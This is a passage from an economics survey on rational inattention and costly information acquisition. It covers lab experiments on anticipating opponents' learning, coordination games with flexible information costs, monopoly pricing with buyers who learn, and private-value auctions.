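Spurlino (2026), in *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, tested whether people can foresee how much an opponent will learn and adjust their own learning to it. In the game, two players must each work out whether a deal, equally likely to be red or blue, favours them. If both accept it, the player whose colour matches the deal gets 90 points and the other gets 10. If either refuses, both get 30. Each player sees a grid of red and blue dots, and the majority colour is the deal's colour. The easy grid has 100 dots and a majority of eight, and the hard one has 225 dots and a majority of five. When the 100 subjects judged grids alone, they were right 84% of the time on the easy grid and 61% on the hard one.

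An opponent with an easy grid is more dangerous, because they refuse more of the deals that are good for you and accept more of those that are bad for you. Players with easy grids accepted about 30% of the deals that favoured the other player and 80% of those that favoured themselves. Accepting blindly against such an opponent earns 31 points on average, barely more than the 30 from refusing. Players with hard grids accepted about 50% and 65% of these deals respectively, so accepting blindly against them earns an average of 38.5.

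Subjects responded strongly to the difficulty of their own grid. With an easy grid, they were 50 percentage points more likely to accept a favourable deal than an unfavourable one, but this gap was 15 points with a hard grid. However, a statistical grouping put 95 of the 100 subjects in a cluster that hardly reacted to the opponent's grid. Their stated beliefs suggest this was because they underestimated how much difficulty affected their opponents. They expected an opponent's gap to be only about 10 points wider with an easy grid than with a hard one, when the true difference was about 35.

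Spurlino then replaced the opponents with computers for 40 new subjects and told them exactly how often each computer accepted each kind of deal. The computers copied the average behaviour of the human players, so the incentives were almost the same as before. This time subjects accepted fewer deals against the more discerning computer, though the change was unclear for unfavourable deals when the subjects' own grid was easy. So people could adjust their attention once they knew what the opponent would do, and their main difficulty was working out how much the opponent would learn.

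This helps explain why the Hamburg buyers did better. Their sellers already knew the quality, so a buyer had to think only about pricing, not about how well someone else could add. The buyers also saw prices in every round, while Spurlino's subjects got no feedback, which may account for part of the difference.

The Hamburg sellers had to predict buyers' learning, and they seem to have done it badly. When τ was 0, buyers in the later rounds accepted only 18.2% of overpriced poor products. Imitation therefore earned sellers about 9 points, compared with about 23 for the low price, which buyers also occasionally refused. Sellers should almost never have imitated, yet they did so 43.6% of the time. When τ was 20, the two prices earned about 24.1 and 24.6 points, so a similar misjudgment would have lost them very few points.

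In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) tested whether people understand what makes others attentive. They paid 600 people either $1.25 or $0.05 for each correct judgment of whether a grid of 225 balls was mostly orange or mostly purple. The better-paid group was right 69% of the time and the other group 63%. Another 393 people then estimated these figures. Their estimates averaged 62% and 56%, which were too low but differed by about the right amount. But only 55% of them expected the better-paid group to be more accurate, and 25% expected it to be less accurate. When a better-paid and a worse-paid person disagreed about a grid, only 22% consistently gave more weight to the better-paid person's judgment. People who were less accurate at the task were less likely to see that higher pay improves accuracy.

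In the same experiment, people also had problems planning their own learning. Subjects studied a grid knowing that they would then see another person's guess and could revise their own answer before it counted. Under a posterior-separable cost that treats the two colours alike, subjects should either study the grid and ignore the guess or follow the guess without studying. If their own information will be weaker than the guess, it will never change their final answer, so they have no reason to acquire it. If it will be stronger, they will never change their answer because of the guess. Subjects should also study no less when the other person is less accurate.

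Neither prediction held. Among subjects who spent at least ten seconds on the grid, about 20% switched when the other person disagreed. Subjects paired with a worse-paid person spent 26 seconds on the grid, while those paired with a better-paid one spent 32. The difference in time may come from the design, since subjects paired with better-paid people had also earned the higher rate in two practice rounds and may have got used to working harder. The switching is harder to explain by subjects misjudging others, because it was just as common among those who knew that higher pay improves accuracy. Dasaratha and He suggest that some people start counting, lose track and then adopt the other person's guess, which would be rational if attention becomes harder to sustain the longer it goes on.

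A prior-free cost doesn't avoid this problem. The two colours were always equally likely, and with that prior fixed, the log-likelihood ratio cost with equal coefficients is also posterior-separable and leads to the same two predictions.

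## Joint investment when each investor chooses what to learn

Suppose many investors are each deciding whether to open a business in a new shopping district. Investing earns θ − 1 + s, where θ measures how good the site is and s is the share of the other investors who invest. Staying out earns 0. Nobody knows θ, but everyone can learn about it before deciding.

Here nature determines the prior over θ, whereas in the bargaining game and the Hamburg market one side's strategy determined the other side's prior. How the cost of a test varies with the prior therefore matters less. It matters more whether similar values of θ are harder to tell apart than distant ones.

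If everyone knew θ, nobody would invest when it was below 0 and everyone would invest when it was above 1. Between 0 and 1, an investor wants to join only if enough others do, so everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. Everyone prefers the first, which pays each investor θ.

### A little noise leaves one equilibrium

In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little noise can remove this multiplicity. In their "global games", each player sees the true state plus a small private error.

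An investor whose signal is 0 thinks that about half of the others have lower signals. Those others won't invest, because they think the site is too poor even if everyone joins. So the investor expects to earn at most 0 − 1 + 1/2, which is negative, and stays out too. This makes investing less attractive to someone with a slightly higher signal. If nobody with a signal below x invests, someone with signal x expects to earn at most about x − 1/2, and repeating the argument rules out investing at any signal below 1/2. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where investors are willing to join even alone. The only equilibrium is therefore to invest when the signal is above 1/2.

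The outcome is inefficient. At θ = 0.4, each investor would earn 0.4 if they all joined, but they all stay out.

### Flexible learning brings the other equilibria back

Yang (2015), in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, let the players choose any experiment at an entropy cost. The logit rule from the commuter's problem then applies, with θ − 1 + s as the payoff from investing. Since all investors use the same rule in equilibrium, the share who invest at each θ must satisfy

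s = p e^((θ−1+s)/λ) / [p e^((θ−1+s)/λ) + 1 − p]

where p is the average of s over the prior. Rearranging gives

λ ln[s/(1 − s)] − s = θ − 1 + λ ln[p/(1 − p)]

The derivative of the left side with respect to s is λ/[s(1 − s)] − 1. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, this derivative is never negative if λ is at least 1/4, so each θ has one solution for s. If λ is below 1/4, the left side rises, falls and rises again as s increases, so some values of θ have three solutions.

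The number 1/4 comes from how strongly investors respond to each other. If the share of others who invest rises by one percentage point, the payoff from investing rises by 0.01. An investor who was equally likely to invest or stay out then becomes 1/(4λ) percentage points more likely to invest. When λ is below 1/4, this response is larger than the change that caused it, so a small rise in investment can lead to a much larger one.

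This agrees with the condition in Yang (2012), *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, the thesis on which the article is based. Yang finds infinitely many equilibria when r/(4μ) is above 1, where r is the loss from investing alone and μ is the unit cost of information. When r = 1, the unit cost must be below 1/4.

In equilibrium, p must also equal the average of the chosen shares, so having several solutions at one θ is not enough. Yang proves that every pattern of choices among the solutions is an equilibrium at some position along the θ axis. The proof requires a prior that spreads well beyond the range from 0 to 1. With a normal prior centred on 1/2, for example, the variance must exceed λ. Otherwise there are also equilibria in which nobody learns and either everyone always invests or nobody ever invests.

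If the prior is normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1, and λ is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the investing share jumps from 0.7% to 99.3% as θ passes 1/2. In other equilibria, the jump happens at a different cutoff. The table shows the approximate range of possible cutoffs in equilibria with a single jump.

| λ | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | none, because investment rises smoothly |
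| 0.2 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

So the outcome becomes harder to predict as information becomes easier to acquire. As λ approaches zero, the possible cutoffs fill the whole range from 0 to 1, including values close to the efficient cutoff of 0. In other equilibria, investment rises, falls and rises again as the site gets better, and each investor follows this pattern only because the others do.

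Yang contrasts this with a model in which investors can buy only a more precise signal, with the same error distribution at every θ. When precision becomes cheap, they buy more of it and end up at the single cutoff of 1/2. They would do better if they could agree to learn only whether θ is above 0. With flexible learning, they can do this without an agreement, because each investor buys only information that is useful given what the others do.

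These models usually give all investors the same prior. *Sequential Information Acquisition* (2026) points out that this also gives them the same reasons to learn, whereas real decision makers probably start with different beliefs.

### When similar sites are hard to tell apart

An equilibrium with a jump requires investors to treat θ = 0.499 very differently from θ = 0.501. Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, make such fine distinctions impossible by assuming that any rule whose investment probability jumps at some θ has an infinite cost. They also assume that moving a rule slightly along the θ axis changes its cost only slightly. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium approaches the cutoff of 1/2 as λ approaches zero.

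To see why, suppose that everyone's chance of investing rises continuously from 0 to 1 in a narrow band around some cutoff ψ. Now suppose one investor moves their own rule slightly to the left, so that they invest a little more often. The additional investments happen inside the band, where the share of others who invest takes every value between 0 and 1. The investor's chance of changing their decision is proportional to the slope of the rule, so each value of the share is equally likely when a change occurs. The additional investments therefore earn ψ − 1 + 1/2 on average. If ψ is 0.3, they lose 0.2 on average, and the investor would rather move the rule to the right. If ψ is 0.7, the investor gains from moving it to the left. The cutoff must be 1/2 for neither move to be worthwhile.

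This calculation changes if everyone else switches abruptly from staying out to investing at 0.3. An investor who sets a slightly lower cutoff invests alone just below 0.3 and loses about 0.7. One who sets a slightly higher cutoff misses a gain of about 0.3. Neither change is worthwhile, and the same is true at any cutoff between 0 and 1.

The entropy cost allows the jump because it does not depend on the distance between states, so values just above and just below 1/2 are no harder to tell apart than distant ones. Morris and Yang prove that when nearby states are this easy to tell apart, every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1 is close to an equilibrium for small enough λ.

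A prior-free cost doesn't by itself solve the problem. Under the fixed-reference version of entropy, the payoff in the logit rule is multiplied by the ratio of θ's prior probability to its reference probability. Several investing shares can again satisfy the rule when λ is below 1/4 if that ratio is 1, or below 1/2 if it is 2.

### Costs that take distance into account

In *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, Hébert and Woodford introduced the neighbourhood-based costs that Dean and Neligh used. These costs are higher for experiments that can give different results in similar states. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2021) applied them to perceptual judgments, coordination games and other problems.

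For a continuous state, one cost of this kind is based on Fisher information, which measures how quickly the chances of the signals change as the state changes. Where the prior is roughly flat, the cost of an investment rule s(θ) is proportional to

∫ s′(θ)² / [s(θ)(1 − s(θ))] dθ

where s′(θ) is the slope of the rule. The least costly way to go from never investing to always investing over a band of width w gives this integral the value π²/w. Halving the width doubles the cost, and a jump costs infinitely much. Morris and Yang confirm that this cost satisfies their conditions, so the cutoff must be close to 1/2 when information is cheap.

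The neighbourhood-based costs are posterior-separable in the strict form, like entropy, so a prior-dependent cost can lead to either one equilibrium or many. Prior-free costs can also lead to either. Morris and Yang adapt the log-likelihood ratio cost of Pomatto and colleagues by making the cost of distinguishing θ from θ′ proportional to |θ − θ′|^(−α). If a rule jumps, the number of pairs of states on opposite sides of the jump and a distance u apart is proportional to u. The total cost near the jump therefore behaves like the integral of u^(1−α) from zero, which is infinite when α is 2 or more. Pomatto and colleagues suggest 1/(i − j)², which corresponds to α = 2 and is just enough to rule out jumps. If α is close to zero, distance hardly matters and there are many equilibria again.

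Jumps can also disappear when they are possible but not worth their information cost. If an investor replaces a jump with a steep slope over a band of width w, the loss in payoff is proportional to w. But if α is slightly below 2, the saving in information cost shrinks more slowly than w as the band narrows. For a narrow enough band, the saving is larger than the loss, so the investor chooses the slope. Removing the jumps in this way is enough to restore the single cutoff.

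An investor who judges a site from noisy measurements, such as customer counts, should find similar cases harder to tell apart, as Dean and Neligh's subjects did with the coloured balls. An information cost that depends on how similar the cases are is therefore more realistic for this investor.

Goryunov and Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, tested the role of jumps. Each subject in a two-player investment game first placed a vertical line on a screen to mark a cutoff. The state then appeared as a dot. Some subjects could still see their line and tell which side the dot was on, while others had to judge by eye after the line disappeared. Without the line, the chance of investing varied continuously with the state, and average behaviour was consistent with the single predicted equilibrium. With the line, the chance of investing jumped,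 and average behaviour was closer to the equilibrium that pays both players more. This supports Morris and Yang's argument about jumps, although subjects did not choose how much information to acquire.

### Learning what other investors know

So far, the investors have learned only about the site, but they might also try to learn what their competitors have heard. Denti (2016) notes that what players know about each other's knowledge is crucial in coordination games such as currency attacks, but that Yang's model lets them learn only about the state. Denti studies unrestricted information acquisition, in which players can learn about the state and each other's signals in any way they like.

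Suppose there are only two investors, and joining pays θ if the other joins and θ − 1 if not. Each can now learn about both θ and the other's decision. Under the entropy cost, the logit rule makes the odds that one investor joins equal to [p/(1 − p)]e^((θ−1)/λ) when the other stays out and [p/(1 − p)]e^(θ/λ) when the other joins. Multiplying these gives the odds that both invest rather than neither:

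P(both)/P(neither) = [p/(1 − p)]² e^((2θ−1)/λ)

For a given p, each θ has only one solution, which changes continuously with θ. With λ = 0.1 and p = 1/2, both investors invest 27% of the time when θ is 0.45 and 73% of the time when it is 0.55. They make different decisions less than 1% of the time in either case. As λ approaches zero, the switch from neither investing to both investing happens at θ = 1/2.

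So the entropy cost can give the global-games result if the investors can learn about each other. Morris and Yang explain that this requires a finite number of investors. With a very large number, the share who invest can reveal θ exactly even if no single decision does, and there are many equilibria again. Many equilibria also return under costs that let investors use perfectly sharp rules, since they can then match their decisions perfectly.

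Hébert and La'O (2023), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Nonfundamental Volatility*, studied large economies in which people learn about both the state and the average action of others. In these "beauty contests", each person typically wants to act in line with both. Under the entropy cost, there is always an efficient equilibrium in which average behaviour depends only on fundamentals, such as productivity, not on shared noise. In the 2020 working version, a cost based on Fisher information leads to inefficiency and to swings in average behaviour unrelated to fundamentals.

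The two costs again differ in how they treat distance. Under a Fisher information cost, if average behaviour barely changes between two states, the states are hard to tell apart by watching that average. Each person's actions then affect how easily others can learn, and nobody takes this into account. Under the entropy cost, the difficulty depends only on the probabilities, so actions don't have this side effect. An economist who uses the entropy cost to ask whether people learn efficiently has therefore partly assumed the answer. Even so, the result guarantees only that an efficient equilibrium exists, and people may not coordinate on it.

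### Buying precision in the laboratory

Szkup and Trevino, in *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, had 104 students at New York University buy information before deciding whether to invest. Each student played 50 rounds with the same partner. Investing cost 18 tokens and paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was at least 0 and the partner also invested. The value of θ came from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. Students could choose only how precise their signal was, so the experiment tests the global-games approach and not flexible learning.

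If both players knew θ, they would do best to invest whenever it was above 18. The global-games argument gives a threshold of 36 when signals are very precise. A player at that threshold thinks the partner is equally likely to invest or not, so the expected return is half of 36, which just covers the cost of 18. With less precise signals, players should rely more on the high prior mean of 50, so the predicted threshold is lower.

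The theory predicted that both partners would buy a signal with a standard deviation of 10 and invest when the signal was above 28.3. The table shows what they bought in the last 25 rounds.

| Standard deviation of error | Price in tokens | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 35.2% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1 | 19.4% |

The predicted precision was the most common choice, and its share had risen from 22% in the first five rounds. But 42% of choices were more precise than predicted and 23% were less precise. These differences persisted, and the average subject chose the same precision in 22 of the last 25 rounds.

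Subjects who bought precise signals set lower thresholds, closer to the efficient level of 18, when they should have set higher ones. They also earned more than the equilibrium prediction, even after paying for the information. Subjects who bought the least precise signals set higher thresholds and earned less than predicted. A quarter of them ignored their signals and always took the same action.

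Szkup and Trevino argue that people who want to cooperate also tend to buy better information. This makes it hard to tell from this experiment alone whether the information itself changed behaviour. Their related study, *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* (Szkup and Trevino, 2020), helps to isolate the effect of information, because the experimenters assigned its precision. It used the same investment game with 202 subjects. The table shows the results for the 144 who did not have to report their beliefs.

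| Standard deviation of error | Predicted threshold | Estimated threshold | Predicted earnings | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | – | – |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

Thresholds were lower with precise signals than with either of the less precise ones, so self-selection can't be the whole explanation. When signals had no error, more than 77% of subjects set their threshold at exactly 18. Repeated play with the same partner doesn't seem to explain the cooperation either, since thresholds were similarly efficient in another session where partners changed every round.

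The other 58 subjects also reported what they believed about θ and about their partner. Their beliefs about θ were fairly accurate, especially with more precise signals. But when signals were precise, they overestimated how likely their partner was to invest, and when signals were noisy, they underestimated it. They seem to have treated certainty about θ as certainty about their partner. In the theory, more precise signals don't make someone at the threshold any surer of what the partner will do.

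The global-games theory predicts that a more precise signal should move behaviour towards the threshold of 36, but it moved behaviour towards 18. This is some evidence against the prediction, although Goryunov and Rigos found support for it. Proving that the theory has only one equilibrium therefore doesn't show that people will play it.

Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, compared a simple game with a single-player version of it. Subjects bought too much information in both, but relied on it too heavily only when they had to anticipate another player's action.

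## A posted price and a buyer who studies the good first

Suppose a buyer can see the price of a good, as in the Hamburg market, but has to work out what the good is worth to them. The good costs nothing to produce, and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This prior is exogenous, as it was for the investors.

A buyer who knows the value accepts a price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) on average. The seller's best price is 1/2, which gives the seller 1/4 and the buyer 1/8 on average. A buyer who knows nothing expects a value of 1/2 and accepts any price up to 1/2. The seller again charges 1/2, but now always sells and takes the whole gain from trade.

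### A buyer who gains by knowing less

In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) asked which signal is best for the buyer if information is free and the seller knows what kind of signal the buyer has, but not its result. For example, a shop may know that its customers all read the same review app, but not what each one learned from it.

Only the buyer's estimate of the value matters for trade. Under the best signal, the chance that this estimate is at least p is

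q/p, for every price p from q up to a highest estimate B

Economists call this unit-elastic demand, and the estimates follow a truncated Pareto distribution. The seller earns p × q/p = q at every price in the range, so she gains nothing by charging more than q. In the buyer's best outcome, the seller charges q and always sells.

The buyer wants q to be as low as possible. But the estimates must average 1/2, which requires q + q ln(B/q) = 1/2, and they cannot be more spread out than the values themselves. The lowest q that meets both conditions is about 0.204, with B at about 0.87. The buyer then gains 0.296, more than twice the gain of a buyer who knows the exact value.

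With this signal, the buyer always buys, even when the good is worth less than 0.204 to them, so the signal helps them only by lowering the price. No other signal is better for the buyer. For any signal that gives the seller a profit of π, Roesler and Szentes construct a less informative Pareto signal that gives the same profit and always leads to trade. The buyer then gets 1/2 − π, so the buyer's best signal minimises the seller's profit.

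### When the seller cannot see what the buyer learned

A mechanic who quotes a price for a repair usually doesn't know how much the customer has read about the job. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) study this situation in *Learning Before Trading*. The buyer privately chooses what to learn, and the seller sets a price based on what they expect the buyer to have learned.

If information is free, 0.204 cannot be an equilibrium price here, because a buyer who expected it would find out whether the good was worth less than 0.204 and refuse if so. In equilibrium, the buyer's signal must therefore reveal with certainty whether the value is above or below the price. The Pareto signal does this at only one price, about 0.715. The seller earns 0.204 at that price, as at every other price in the range, so 0.715 is an equilibrium price.

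| Buyer's information | Price | Chance of sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Pareto signal, seen by seller | 0.204 | 100% | 0.204 | 0.296 |
| Pareto signal, hidden from seller | 0.715 | 28% | 0.204 | 0.041 |

With free and hidden information, there is an equilibrium for every seller profit π from 0.204 to 0.25, at a price of ½(1 + √(1 − 4π)). A higher profit goes with a lower price, so the buyer and seller rank the equilibria the same way. Both do best with full learning, where the price is 0.5, and worst in the equilibrium where the price is 0.715.

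### Why a small cost leads to the worst equilibrium

Ravid and colleagues prove that as the cost of information approaches zero, the outcome approaches the worst of the equilibria that exist when information is free, rather than the full-learning outcome.

When learning takes effort, a buyer who learns must be facing a price they can't predict. If they could predict it, they would learn only whether to buy, which would leave them with one of two estimates of the good's value. The seller would then charge one of those estimates. At the lower one, the buyer would always buy, so learning would be useless. At the higher one, the buyer would never gain from trade, so they would do better not to learn.

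The prices must also cover the whole range of the buyer's estimates. If the seller never charged anything between 0.4 and 0.5, a buyer could merge estimates of 0.4 and 0.5 into one, pay less for information and do equally well from trade. The seller will use every price in the range only if each earns the same profit, so the estimates must follow a truncated Pareto distribution.

This is true at every positive cost, so it is also true in the limit, which must also be a free-information equilibrium. Of all the truncated Pareto signals, only the one with the lowest profit shows whether the value is above or below some price in its range. The limit therefore has a price of 0.715.

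The equilibrium is easy to calculate when the cost is κ times the variance of the buyer's estimate:

| κ | Range of prices | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain after learning costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 to 0.52 | 0.392 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.87, but 0.715 half the time | 0.204 | 0.053 |
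| Near 0 | almost always 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |

When κ falls from 1 to 0.75, both sides lose. Below that, the seller's profit stays the same and the buyer continues to lose.

The effect can eliminate trade. If the good costs 0.5 to produce and the buyer knows its value, the seller charges 0.75 and sells a quarter of the time. But Ravid and colleagues show that when the buyer must learn the value and the production cost is at least the average value, as it is here, trade disappears as the learning cost approaches zero.

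Ravid and colleagues first prove the result for smooth costs under which extra information always has a positive marginal cost, then extend it to every posterior-separable cost with a continuous, strictly convex function, including the entropy cost. Since nature fixes the prior, and it is uniform here, the fixed-reference version of entropy gives the same answer. The shape of the prior matters more. For some irregular priors, the seller's profit still falls to its minimum, but the buyer may do better than their worst outcome.

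A more serious doubt is whether real buyers would respond to such small costs. When κ is 0.01, a buyer who learned the exact value would lose at most 0.0002 compared with the equilibrium plan. A buyer who ignored so small a loss might learn everything, and a seller who expected this would charge 0.5. Ravid and colleagues suggest that their theory could explain why experienced traders get better prices than novices, and they cite evidence that frequent bond traders do. But frequent traders are also valuable customers, which could explain their better prices without any difference in information.

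### When the buyer sees the price before learning

Shops often post a price before the buyer studies the good. In *Screening Inattentive Buyers* (Mensch, 2021), the seller first announces a menu. Each option gives the buyer the good with some probability in return for a payment. The prior is again exogenous.

In Mensch's example, the good is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, and the buyer has an entropy cost of learning with λ = 1. At a price of 3, an uninformed buyer would be indifferent between buying and not buying, so even a faint hint about the value would be useful, and faint hints cost almost nothing. The seller would have to cut the price to 0.69 to stop the buyer from learning.

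The seller earns more by letting the buyer learn. The Matějka–McKay rule gives the buyer's response to each price, and the seller's best price is about 4.05. The buyer accepts it 43% of the time and is then 98.5% sure that the good is worth 6, so they value it at 5.91 on average. The seller can't charge 5.91, because a buyer who expected to gain nothing from buying would have no reason to learn. The seller earns about 1.7, and the buyer keeps 0.36 after the cost of learning.

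If information were free, the seller would charge 6, sell half the time and earn 3. If learning were impossible, the seller would charge 3, always sell and again earn 3. The seller therefore does worse when learning is possible but costly than at either extreme.

Offering more options gives the seller only limited control. Suppose a buyer who walks away believes there is a 1/6 chance that the good is worth 6. Then the only offer that can lead a buyer to a belief of 5/6 is a 54% chance of getting the good for a payment of 1.61. If the seller raises the chance of getting the good to 60%, the payment must be 1.94, and a buyer who accepts believes there is an 88% chance that the good is worth 6. Mensch shows more generally that one option and the belief that goes with it determine the payment and belief for every other option. The seller can still choose how often the buyer reaches each belief.

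With two possible values, a single price is the best menu if the graph of the required payment against the buyer's belief always curves the same way. It does in this example, so no menu earns more than a single price of 4.05. With some other learning costs, the graph curves both ways, and the seller may earn more by adding an option that delivers the good only some of the time. A seller never needs such an option when the buyer already knows the value.

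### A menu of qualities

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information* (2022), Mensch, Ravid and Thereze consider a seller who offers several qualities at different prices, such as an insurer with several plans. The buyer sees the menu and then learns how much they value quality. The buyer's prior is exogenous, and the cost of learning depends only on how spread out their estimates are.

Suppose the buyer gains θq − t from paying t for quality q, where θ lies between 1 and 3 and averages 2. Producing quality q costs q²/2, so the efficient quality for an uninformed buyer is 2. If learning costs five times the variance of the buyer's estimate of θ, the seller prefers the buyer to stay uninformed. To prevent learning, the seller must charge q²/20 less than the buyer's expected value. This discount grows with quality, so the seller offers a quality of 1.82 at a price of 3.47. Quality is inefficiently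 low, even though the buyer has no private information, because the buyer could have acquired some.

In this example, doubling the cost of learning reduces the buyer's gain from 0.165 to 0.091 and raises the seller's profit from 1.82 to 1.90. When this cost is low, raising it can instead reduce profit, because the seller wants the buyer to learn more and has to offer a reward that grows with the cost. A tool that helps people compare insurance plans can therefore leave them worse off once the insurer changes its menu of plans.

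In the standard theory, buyers know their own tastes, and those who value quality most get the efficient quality. Mensch and colleagues find that when learning costs are steep, these buyers get less than the efficient quality. The seller also needs at most two purchasing options, however many types of buyer there are.

### When the seller's choice of quality sets the prior

In Fabbri's fixed-price market, the buyer's prior depends on how often the producer supplies zero quality and how often some high quality q. Let a be the chance that the buyer accepts a worthless product and b the chance that they accept a good one. With a price of p and a production cost of α per unit of quality, the producer is indifferent between the two when

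pb − αq = pa

No quality close to q can be more profitable either. Under the logit rule, this requires b(1 − b) = αλ/p. The table shows the results when the price is 10 and each unit of quality costs 0.1 to produce and is worth 1 to the buyer.

| λ | High quality | Share of products that are good | Chance of sale | Producer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 29.5 | 32% | 40% | 3.05 |
| 20 | 61.6 | 9% | 17% | 1.07 |
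| 10 | 88.6 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.01 |

As attention becomes easier, the required quality rises and trade nearly vanishes. Anything that reduces the required quality can therefore help the producer. When λ is 10, halving the price raises profit from 0.01 to 0.54, and doubling the production cost raises it to 1.07. Fabbri also shows that there would be no trade at all if the producer paid for quality only after a sale.

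The two families of cost can give very different predictions here. In the last row of the table, the buyer gains an average of 0.14 from trade, and the inspection costs 0.11 because they are already 99.8% sure that the product is worthless. If the two qualities were equally likely, an equally accurate inspection would cost 5.1. If it cost 5.1 whatever the buyer's prior, they would not inspect for a gain of 0.14, so this equilibrium would disappear. About 7% of products would have to be good, instead of 0.2%, for the inspection to be worth that cost.

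## Private-value auctions: how much bidders learn about their own value

In 2024, five bidders for the financial company AssetMark reached the second round of its sale and gained access to a detailed virtual data room. Ozbek (2026), in *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, gives this as an example of bidders learning before they make final offers. A buyer facing a posted price has to predict one seller's decision, but the price in an auction comes from rival bids, so what is worth learning depends on how much the rivals have learned. The auctions below have private values, so a bidder can't learn anything about their own value from a rival's information.

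### Two sealed-bid formats

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020).

In a second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 0.6. Bidding 0.7 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 0.6 and 0.7, and the bidder then wins at a loss. Bidding 0.5 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. For the same reason, a risk-neutral bidder who is unsure of the value should bid its expected value. In a first-price auction, a bidder has to bid less than the expected value to expect any profit, and how much less depends on the rivals.

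With symmetric bidders, private values and fixed information, the two formats earn the same average revenue. Ozbek (2025), in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, warns that this equality can fail when bidders choose what to learn. The equality still holds if symmetric bidders learn secretly before bidding. The gain from a slightly higher expected value is then proportional to the chance of winning, which is the same in both formats, so bidders have the same incentive to learn.

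Revenue equivalence can fail when auction formats differ in when bidders can learn their values. Gretschko (2012), in *The failure of the revenue equivalence principle*, compares a first-price auction with a descending one, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Bidders in the descending auction can watch the price before deciding whether to learn, which makes learning more attractive. When information is cheap enough, the descending auction is more efficient, but the first-price auction raises more revenue.

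### Two bidders who can learn anything

*Auctions with flexible information acquisition* (Kim and Koh, 2022) studies bidders who can choose any experiment before bidding, at a posterior-separable cost. Each bidder's value is either high or low, and there is one symmetric equilibrium. The case of two bidders in a second-price auction with an entropy cost can be solved by hand.

Let the item be worth 0 or 1 to each bidder, with equal probability and independently. A bidder's posterior p is the probability that it is worth 1. This is also its expected value, so the bidder bids p. Let F(x) be the chance that the rival's posterior is at most x. A bidder with posterior p gains p − b against any rival bid b below p, and averaging over the rival's bids gives

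∫₀ᵖ F(x) dx

The slope of this payoff at p is F(p), the chance of winning. Tian (2026) points out in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* that the slope never falls as p rises, so better information can't reduce a bidder's expected payoff in the auction.

The true values have only two levels, but the bids can't be limited to two levels or any other small set. For example, suppose the rival knew their value exactly and bid 0 or 1. A bidder who learned nothing and bid 0.5 would win for free half the time and earn 0.25 on average. A bidder who knew their own value would also earn 0.25, so nobody would have a reason to learn it.

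Suppose instead that the rival learned nothing and always bid 0.5. A signal that is right 60% of the time would give the bidder a posterior of 0.6 half the time. The bidder would gain 0.1 in those cases, or 0.05 on average. With λ = 0.25, this signal costs only 0.005. The bidder has the same incentive to learn at any bid that the rival makes with positive probability, because even a weak signal is enough to decide whether to bid slightly more or slightly less.

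Equilibrium bids must also cover a continuous range. If there were a gap, a bidder would acquire less information by merging the posteriors on either side of it, as the buyer facing an unpredictable posted price would.

Within the range, the bidder must be indifferent between spreading posteriors out and merging them. The auction payoff has slope F(p), and the entropy cost has slope λ ln[p/(1 − p)]. The difference between the two must be constant, since otherwise the bidder would prefer some posteriors to others. By symmetry, F(1/2) is 1/2, so

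F(p) = 1/2 + λ ln[p/(1 − p)]

The range ends where F reaches 0 and 1, which gives endpoints of 1 − h and h, where

h = 1/(1 + e^(−1/(2λ)))

Above h, the chance of winning is already 1, while extra certainty keeps getting more expensive, so no bidder goes further.

With λ = 0.25, h is 0.881 and bids run from 0.119 to 0.881. The seller receives the lower bid, which averages

∫₀¹ [1 − F(x)]² dx = 0.359

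Each bidder gains 0.141 from the auction and spends 0.032 on learning, which leaves 0.108. A bidder who learned nothing and bid 0.5 against this rival would earn the same. In equilibrium, therefore, neither bidder has a positive reason to learn exactly the predicted amount, and real bidders could depart a long way from it without losing anything.

### Cheaper information and more rivals

The table shows how the outcome changes with λ. The third column is the average value of the item to the winner, before subtracting learning costs.

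| Cost of information | Range of bids | Value to winner | Seller's revenue | Each bidder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning impossible | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.031 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.060 |
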